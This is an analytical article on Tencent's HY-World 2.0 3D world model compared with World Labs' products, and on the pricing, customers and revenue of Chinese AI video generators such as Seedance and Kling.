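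The whole process takes 10 minutes, according to Tencent, but its own figures for the stages add up to 712 seconds, which is nearly 12:

- 15 seconds for the panorama
- 182 seconds to plan the paths
- 286 seconds to generate new views
- 102 seconds to estimate and align the distances
- 127 seconds to build the splats

Tencent split the test across several Nvidia H20 chips but did not say how many. The same test would take longer on a single chip.

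### The comparison with Marble

The best-known commercial product of this kind is Marble, made by World Labs, an American company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), the company opened it to everyone on 12 November 2025. Marble accepts text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout, and users can edit a world, enlarge it or join it to others. Like HY-World 2.0, it exports splats, meshes and videos, but World Labs has kept the model closed.

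Tencent compared HY-World 2.0 with Marble 1.0 as it was on 30 March 2026. It gave both systems the same panorama in one set of examples and the same ordinary picture in the other. Tencent found that Marble often departed from the input, and that its scenes became blurred or incomplete when the camera moved far from the start. HY-World 2.0 stayed closer to the input and produced sharper fences, cars and furniture.

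This evidence is thin because Tencent published pictures from only a handful of scenes, without scores, a vote or an explanation of how it chose them. The summary of its report calls the two systems comparable, while the detailed section calls HY-World 2.0 better. Still, the examples show that a model anyone can download could produce scenes of roughly the same standard as a leading closed product.

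World Labs has since presented a new model in *Atlas* (2026), published on 1 September. The model produces both video and 3D scenes, including up to a minute of 1440p video along a camera path chosen by the user. World Labs released Atlas on 12 November, with tools for relighting splats and converting them to meshes. Nobody appears to have compared Atlas with HY-World 2.0.

In September the company also agreed to be acquired by the chipmaker AMD. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the price at $8.2 billion. World Labs (2026) expected the deal to close by the end of the year, if regulators approved it.

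### What users receive

A finished HY-World 2.0 scene includes the panorama, point cloud, splats and mesh. Tencent's model page lists programs that can import the results, including Unity and Unreal Engine for games, Blender for 3D art and Isaac Sim for training robots in simulation. In Tencent's own viewer, WorldLens, users can walk through the scene in first person or steer a character up stairs.

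Tencent wrote in April that it was releasing all the code and weights, but outsiders had to wait another month for most of them.

| Date in 2026 | What Tencent released |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Technical report, and WorldMirror 2.0 with its weights |
| 11 May | HY-Pano 2.0 with its weights |
| 18 May | WorldStereo 2.0's weights and the code for generating whole worlds |

Until 18 May, outsiders could reconstruct a real place from photographs but could not run the full process that turns one photograph into a world. Running HY-Pano 2.0 also takes far more memory than a gaming computer's graphics card has, because its roughly 80 billion weights need about 160 gigabytes at two bytes each. Tencent offers an alternative with about 425 million weights, whose name suggests that it is an add-on for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. People without enough memory could apply to use the system on Tencent's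 website, according to Zhitong Finance's *Tencent releases and open-sources the Hunyuan 3D World Model 2.0* (2026).

Tencent describes HY-World 2.0 as open source, but its licences for 3D models have had significant limits. The licence that Tencent (2025) published for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, an older, separate model, gives no permission to use it in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of software licences, also has extra terms for companies whose products had more than a million monthly users when the model came out. HY-World 2.0 may well have similar terms, so a European game studio would need to check its licence before using it.

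### Use in games and robotics

Zhitong Finance described HY-World 2.0 as suitable for game maps and level prototypes. This seems realistic, because a rough scene is enough for a designer to judge whether a street is too narrow for a chase. But no well-known game or robotics project appears to have announced using it. The model page showed 2,559 downloads in a month, which suggests interest mainly from researchers and hobbyists.

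HY-World 2.0's mesh covers the scene as a continuous surface, so a simulated robot could bump into a table but could not pick up the apple on it unless someone first separated the two. Hyper3D WorldGen, which a Shanghai company released on 1 September, makes a separate 3D model of each object it identifies in a picture, including the parts that other objects hide, according to 智东西's *一张图生成3D梦中情房，桌椅摆件随心换，又一世界生成模型来了* (2026). It also estimates each object's mass and friction. In a demonstration, fruit rolled into a sink when pushed, and a whole scene took two to three minutes to generate. The company says customers already use the system to train robots in simulation.

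Tencent appears not to have released a newer version of HY-World by early December 2026. After the April launch, it planned to improve the quality and reusability of its 3D output and the reconstruction of real places, according to KrASIA's *Tencent’s HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds*. Its latest 3D release, Hy3D 3.6, makes single objects. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026) reported more detailed shapes and more realistic materials. 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy3D 3.6，支持200万面与8K PBR贴图* added that Tencent had connected the model to its platform for making game assets. Such a generator could supply the separate apple that HY-World 2.0 lacks, though Tencent has not announced a combined product.

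### Stored scenes and live video

A table on Tencent's model page compares HY-World 2.0 with live video models such as Google's Genie 3 and rates Tencent's approach better in every row. Tencent's case is strongest on permanence, because a stored scene doesn't gradually change or lose earlier details. The scene can still contain mistakes from generation, but they stay in place, and an artist can find and fix them.

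Editing is more of a trade-off. With a stored scene, a designer can move the car exactly two metres to the left without changing anything else, but has to know how to use 3D software and may first have to separate the car from its surroundings. A user of Happy Oyster can ask for rain, but the model may not add it, or may change something else as well.

Tencent's table leaves out moving content, where live video has a clear advantage. The splats in HY-World 2.0 don't move, so the river does not flow and nobody comes out of the bakery. Developers can add animated characters in a game engine, but they have to make or buy them. Reflections on the car also don't shift as the viewer walks past, because Tencent gave each splat one colour for all viewing angles after finding that varying the colour produced odd tints. Live models can generate all this movement, though not always reliably. According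 to H-EmbodVis' *HyDRA*, they often lose track of a moving person or animal that leaves the picture and comes back.

Whether HY-World 2.0 needs less computing than a live video model depends on how often people use the scene. HY-World 2.0 generates the scene once, and then each viewer's own computer draws the splats. A live model needs powerful chips for every second of every session. If Tencent used eight chips for the 712 seconds of generation, or about 95 minutes of chip time, and a live model occupies one similar chip per user, the stored scene would use less chip time after about 32 three-minute sessions. Live video would therefore use less for one person who wants a quick look at an imaginary street, while the stored scene would use far less for a game level that thousands of people play.

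## What video generation costs and who pays for it

At ByteDance's official price in March 2026, a 15-second Seedance 2.0 clip at 720p cost about 14 yuan, or $2. That is far less than a film crew costs, but a finished video needs many clips, and each clip may take several attempts. The main customers are advertising agencies and makers of short dramas, and television and film producers have started to join them. The best available financial figures come from Kuaishou, whose Kling business brings in hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a year but lost money in 2025.

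### Why video needs so much computing

A 15-second 720p clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, each 1,280 × 720 pixels. *Seedance 1.0* describes an encoder that compresses video 4-fold in time and 16-fold in both width and height, so the clip becomes 80 × 45 × 90 = 324,000 tokens. A chatbot would need about as many tokens for a very long novel, and a video model has to process all of them again at every step as it turns noise into video.

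If every token in a 15-second clip of 324,000 tokens drew on every other, each layer of the network would handle about 105 billion pairings. A 30-second clip has 648,000 tokens and four times as many pairings, about 420 billion. The rest of the network's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so doubling the clip's length requires between two and four times as much computation overall.

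Seedance 1.0 avoids most of this computation by splitting up the attention. Its within-frame layers need about 1.2 billion pairings for the 15-second clip, one-ninetieth of the full number, and twice as many if the clip is twice as long. Its across-time layers still need four times as many pairings when the length doubles, but their windows keep the number much lower than full attention would. ByteDance has not published the window size, but with 100 equal windows, each of these layers would need about 1 billion pairings for the 15-second clip.

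Distillation reduces the number of steps, and smaller savings come from the software around the model. For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance doubled the decoder's speed by narrowing its last stages, and merged small operations into larger ones so that each chip could process 15% more clips.

### Seedance's official prices

ByteDance charges by the token, with a formula that Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared* and other resellers publish:

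tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

1,024 is 4 × 16 × 16, the factor by which Seedance 1.0 compresses video. Seedance 2.5 may therefore compress video at the same rate, though ByteDance could have kept an old billing unit. Under this formula, a 30-second clip costs exactly twice as much as a 15-second one, so ByteDance has to pay for any extra attention computation that longer clips need.

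TechNode (2026) reported in March that Seedance 2.0 cost 46 yuan per million tokens. It also reported that a 15-second clip used 308,880 tokens, which is consistent with a frame of 1,248 by 704 pixels. CometAPI, a reseller, says the official price of Seedance 2.5 on BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud service abroad, is $10.70 per million tokens.

| 720p video made without a reference clip | Per second | 15-second clip |
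|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, official price in China, March 2026 | 0.95 yuan ($0.13) | 14.2 yuan ($2.00) |
| Seedance 2.5, official price abroad | $0.23 | $3.47 |
| Seedance 2.0 through resellers such as Higgsfield | $0.30 | $4.50 |
| Seedance 2.5 through fal, August 2026 | $0.47 | $7.10 |

The third row comes from *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* and the last from Apiframe's *Provider comparison*. Apiframe found resellers charging between $0.67 and $2.36 for a five-second Seedance 2.5 clip, compared with $1.16 from BytePlus, but the lowest price was a "start-from" rate that may not apply to 720p.

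Reference clips can raise the bill considerably. ByteDance charges a lower rate when the user supplies video, $6.40 per million tokens, but it bills for the input footage as well as the output. Generating five seconds of 720p video can therefore cost up to $4.84, the price with 30 seconds of reference footage.

These figures are not enough to tell whether Seedance is cheaper than HappyHorse, Kling 4.0 or Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. That comparison would require each model's official price at the same resolution, with sound included.

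### The discounts of September 2026

In the first half of the year, even customers with contracts worth 10 million yuan a year could rarely get a discount on Seedance. By August and September its sales staff were offering discounts themselves, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. A company that resells the API told the publication that Seedance 2.0 sold for as little as 55% of the list price, and Seedance 2.5 for as little as 88% if the customer spent close to a million yuan a month. These discounts were negotiated, and ByteDance does not appear to have cut its public prices.

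At 55% of the list price, a second of 720p video from Seedance 2.0 would cost about 0.52 yuan. The article also quotes a retail price of 0.44 yuan without giving the resolution. That is almost exactly the full list price at 480p, so it may not be a discount. For Seedance 2.5, the quoted price of 1.36 yuan a second at 720p is about 12% below the BytePlus price, which matches the reported discount.

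The reseller attributed the discounts largely to H3, a model MiniMax announced on 31 July and soon released for anyone to run. A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20% of Seedance's customers, mostly small ones in areas such as advertising and 2D animation. The same person said Seedance's revenue had recently begun to fall.

H3 is clearly cheaper, but reports differ on how much. 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* gives an API price of 0.8 yuan a second and calls it one-twelfth of Seedance 2.5's. At 720p it would be about half. The September article gives roughly 0.1 yuan, which probably applies to companies that run H3 on their own machines. One drama company spent 150,000 yuan to run H3 itself, then went back to buying Seedance because polishing a single clip sometimes took nearly two hours.

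### What a usable clip costs

BytePlus does not charge for failed generations, but it does charge for completed clips with visible flaws, such as an actor growing a sixth finger. The customer pays for an average of five clips per usable one when 20% are usable, and about 1.1 when 90% are. 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* says Seedance 2.0 raised the usable share from 20% to 90%. It gives no source for these percentages, but they show why producers were willing to pay more for a better model.

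Seedance 2.5's draft mode makes failed attempts cheaper. ByteDance calculates that it saves 57% for someone who needs four attempts at a five-second clip, DoNews reports. Pika, another reseller, charges about 18% as much for a 480p attempt as for one at 1080p, so four drafts and a final version cost as much as 1.72 attempts at 1080p, also 57% less than four. The saving depends on the final version turning out like the draft.

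An ambitious film can need many attempts. Higgsfield spent $500,000 on *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film in which AI generated every frame. Computing accounted for $400,000 of that, or about $70 for each second of the finished film, which is hundreds of times the price of generating a second once. Higgsfield recorded 115,446 generations, at about $3.50 each. The team needed between 4,000 and 5,000 for one fight in the middle of the film, but only 10 to 20 for some later scenes. Much of the spending therefore went on generations made while the team was still learning how to write the prompts.

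### Short dramas

The biggest market for AI video in China is short drama, melodramatic stories told in very short episodes made for phones. Chinese platforms released nearly 550,000 of these dramas in the first ten months of 2026, and more than 94% used AI, according to official figures that 钛媒体 cites. A finished minute of a realistic AI drama usually costs between 800 and 1,000 yuan.

One producer told 钛媒体 that an ordinary AI drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan, while one with real actors often costs 400,000 to 500,000. He spends no more than a third of the budget on models, because spending more would leave too little for wages and profit. A third of a 50,000-yuan budget would buy almost five hours of Seedance 2.0 footage at the list price, enough for about five attempts at each second of the finished drama.

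Cheap production soon led companies to make too many dramas. Only about 2% of Chinese short dramas become hits, so companies made more dramas to get more hits, but viewers had no more time to watch them. By September some companies were laying off staff. Many had looked for new audiences abroad, where some platforms' payments had dropped to a dollar or less per 10,000 views. One group earned less than 200,000 yuan in total from five dramas it made for foreign viewers, although several of them passed 20 million views within two weeks.

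This threatens ByteDance's sales because the company depends heavily on these customers. DoNews reports that Seedance reaches nearly 95% of the short-drama industry. A few tenths of a yuan per second matter far more to a producer whose drama barely covers its costs than to one who is earning well. Many producers now use Seedance for close-ups of realistic actors and cheaper models for the rest.

### Advertising, resellers and film

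Higgsfield is the clearest example of demand from advertisers. It gives customers access to models from ByteDance, Kuaishou, MiniMax, Alibaba and Google, and to tools for turning clips into finished advertisements. In June 2026 its revenue passed $500 million a year, up from $230 million in January, and about 70% of it came from advertising agencies, 钛媒体 reports. Subscriptions start at $9 a month, while large companies may spend more than $200,000 a year.

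An agency can use Higgsfield to change the actor or lighting in an advertisement and make ten versions without another day of filming. The agency can also switch to a different model without changing its workflow. This helps Chinese companies reach American customers, but also makes those companies easy to replace.

Television producers use Seedance mainly for shots that would be expensive or dangerous to film. It generated 918 shots, totalling 46 minutes, for the Chinese romance series 早春晴朗, including a mudslide that the production could not have afforded to film. The American director Jon Erwin used it to redo many of the effects in *Young Washington* during the last two weeks before delivery. These examples come from DoNews' promotional column and do not include what the productions paid. ByteDance's cloud business offers film and television projects up to 1 million yuan each in support,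 including free computing, so some of this use brings ByteDance marketing rather than revenue.

Kuaishou is also looking for film customers. The animated feature *MINIBOTS* uses Kling in its production, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Kuaishou offers a faster, cheaper version, Kling 4.0 Flash, for advertisers and makers of short dramas, who need a lot of video quickly.

### What Seedance and Kling earn

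ByteDance, a private company, does not appear to have published Seedance's revenue or confirmed an investor's post that puts it at $2 billion a year. 钛媒体 reports that Seedance 2.0 accounted for more than 40% of the tokens that customers used on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service in China, and that about half of its use came from abroad by the end of June. Converting either figure into revenue would require the total number of tokens and the prices customers actually paid.

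A rough calculation for Chinese short dramas suggests that $2 billion is possible. If each of the roughly 517,000 AI dramas released in ten months had spent a third of a typical budget on models, the total would have been 9 to 14 billion yuan, or about $1.3 to $2.1 billion. These dramas probably brought Seedance much less, because many people make them at home on tiny budgets and some of the money went to other models. But the calculation leaves out Seedance's advertising, film and foreign customers. The investor's figure could be about right, but it isn't established.

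Kling's revenue is much better documented because Kuaishou is listed on the stock exchange.

| Period | Kling's revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 1.1 billion yuan | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | More than 650 million yuan | Up more than 300% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | More than 850 million yuan | Up more than 200% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (brokers' forecast) | About 850 million yuan | – |

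The first two rows come from 界面新闻's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026), the third from TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026), and the forecast from DoNews.

Kling grew very fast until spring and then appears to have levelled off. In March its revenue was already nearly $500 million a year. The forecast of 850 million yuan a quarter is about $510 million a year, so if it was right, Kling had hardly grown by September. The August article in 钛媒体 said Kling was approaching $1 billion a year, which these figures do not support.

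According to *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升* (罗, 2026), Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said in November that customers' payments had risen after Kling 4.0 became fully available on 15 October. He attributed the rise to businesses using the API and professionals with paid subscriptions, but the report doesn't give its size. Kling had nearly 50,000 business customers by June, up from 30,000 at the end of 2025. Between 70% and 75% of its revenue comes from abroad, especially North America.

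### Kuaishou's plan to separate and finance Kling

Kling lost about 1.9 billion yuan in 2025, considerably more than its revenue. On 2 July 2026 Kuaishou announced that outside investors would put up to 20.4 billion yuan (about $3 billion) into the company that runs Kling. The deal valued Kling at about $18 billion. *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) reported the day after the announcement that a stock exchange filing had confirmed the plan.

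Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, state funds and entertainment companies invested in Kling, although Alibaba and Tencent also develop their own video technology. The investors were to receive up to 16.67% of Kling, with another 15% set aside for staff. Kuaishou would keep about 68%, so Kling's revenue and losses would still appear in Kuaishou's accounts. Kuaishou also promised that, for at least five years, it would not control another business that mainly makes video generation models.

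Kuaishou said the separation would make Kling's value clearer and attract investors who wanted to own an AI video business but not a social media company. The separation also brought in money for chips at a difficult time. Kuaishou planned capital spending of 26 billion yuan in 2026, mostly on computing for Kling and its other models, up from about 11 billion in 2025, according to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026).

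The deal closed on 30 October and brought in about 19.8 billion yuan. Kling now has to grow quickly enough to attract stock market investors. Jiang reported in July that Kling aimed to start the listing process in Hong Kong within a year, and DoNews gives early 2027 as the target. If Kling has not listed by 30 October 2031, the deal's investors can demand their money back with 8% simple interest a year, which would come to roughly 27.7 billion yuan after five years.

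Kuaishou reported a net loss of 960 million yuan (about $144 million) for the third quarter, and its shares fell 11.3% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Kling was only part of the reason. Research and development costs rose by about 1.5 billion yuan from a year earlier, but revenue fell by about 4 billion because of weaker advertising and live-streaming.

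### Why Chinese companies expanded while OpenAI withdrew

ByteDance and Kuaishou can earn money from AI video in ways that OpenAI could not. ByteDance puts Seedance in its editing apps and sells it through its cloud service. Kuaishou shows AI dramas in its own app and sells advertising to the companies that make them. The number of short dramas active on the app each day more than quadrupled between January and September, and spending on marketing for dramas and similar content more than doubled. But this growth was too small to keep Kuaishou's total advertising revenue from falling by 11%. OpenAI also had a popular app and an API, so having places to sell video does not guarantee enough buyers.

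The difference in customers is more convincing. Most people used Sora for fun and paid for it, if at all, mainly through ChatGPT subscriptions. Many Kling and Seedance customers need video for their work and can save money by generating it. A drama producer who replaces a film crew with generated video has a reason to keep paying after the novelty wears off. But many of these customers depend on a saturated market.

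Lower prices explain less, because Seedance 2.0's official launch price was about $0.13 a second, the same as an analyst's estimate of what it cost OpenAI to make a second of Sora video. Customers who mainly wanted low prices later turned to MiniMax. But ByteDance may have had lower production costs than OpenAI. TMTPost (钛媒体) cites two other publications that put Seedance's gross margin at 70% and 90%. If either is right, a second of video cost ByteDance between one and four cents. Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing the model, so Seedance could still have lost money overall.

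Kuaishou appears more willing than OpenAI to accept losses on video generation. Kling's losses in 2025 averaged roughly $750,000 a day, not far below the $1 million a day that Sora was reportedly losing before OpenAI closed it. Kuaishou responded by spending more and finding investors to share the cost. ByteDance may not need to accept losses, because its sales of Seedance could be profitable.

A shortage of computing power alone does not explain the difference, because Chinese companies had one too. According to DoNews' *BAT同台投资30亿美元，可灵完成视频生成最高融资* (2026), Kling's head, Gai Kun, recalled that his team began with a mix of chips, many of them not from Nvidia, that no leading video company would have chosen. The other uses each company had for its chips probably mattered more. OpenAI urgently needed them for coding and business products, which were likely to bring a better return. For Kuaishou,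 whose main businesses were shrinking, Kling was one of the few chances to grow. ByteDance also needs chips for its chatbot, Doubao, but it plans to spend about 200 billion yuan this year on equipment and other long-term investments, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou, and can afford to develop both the chatbot and video.
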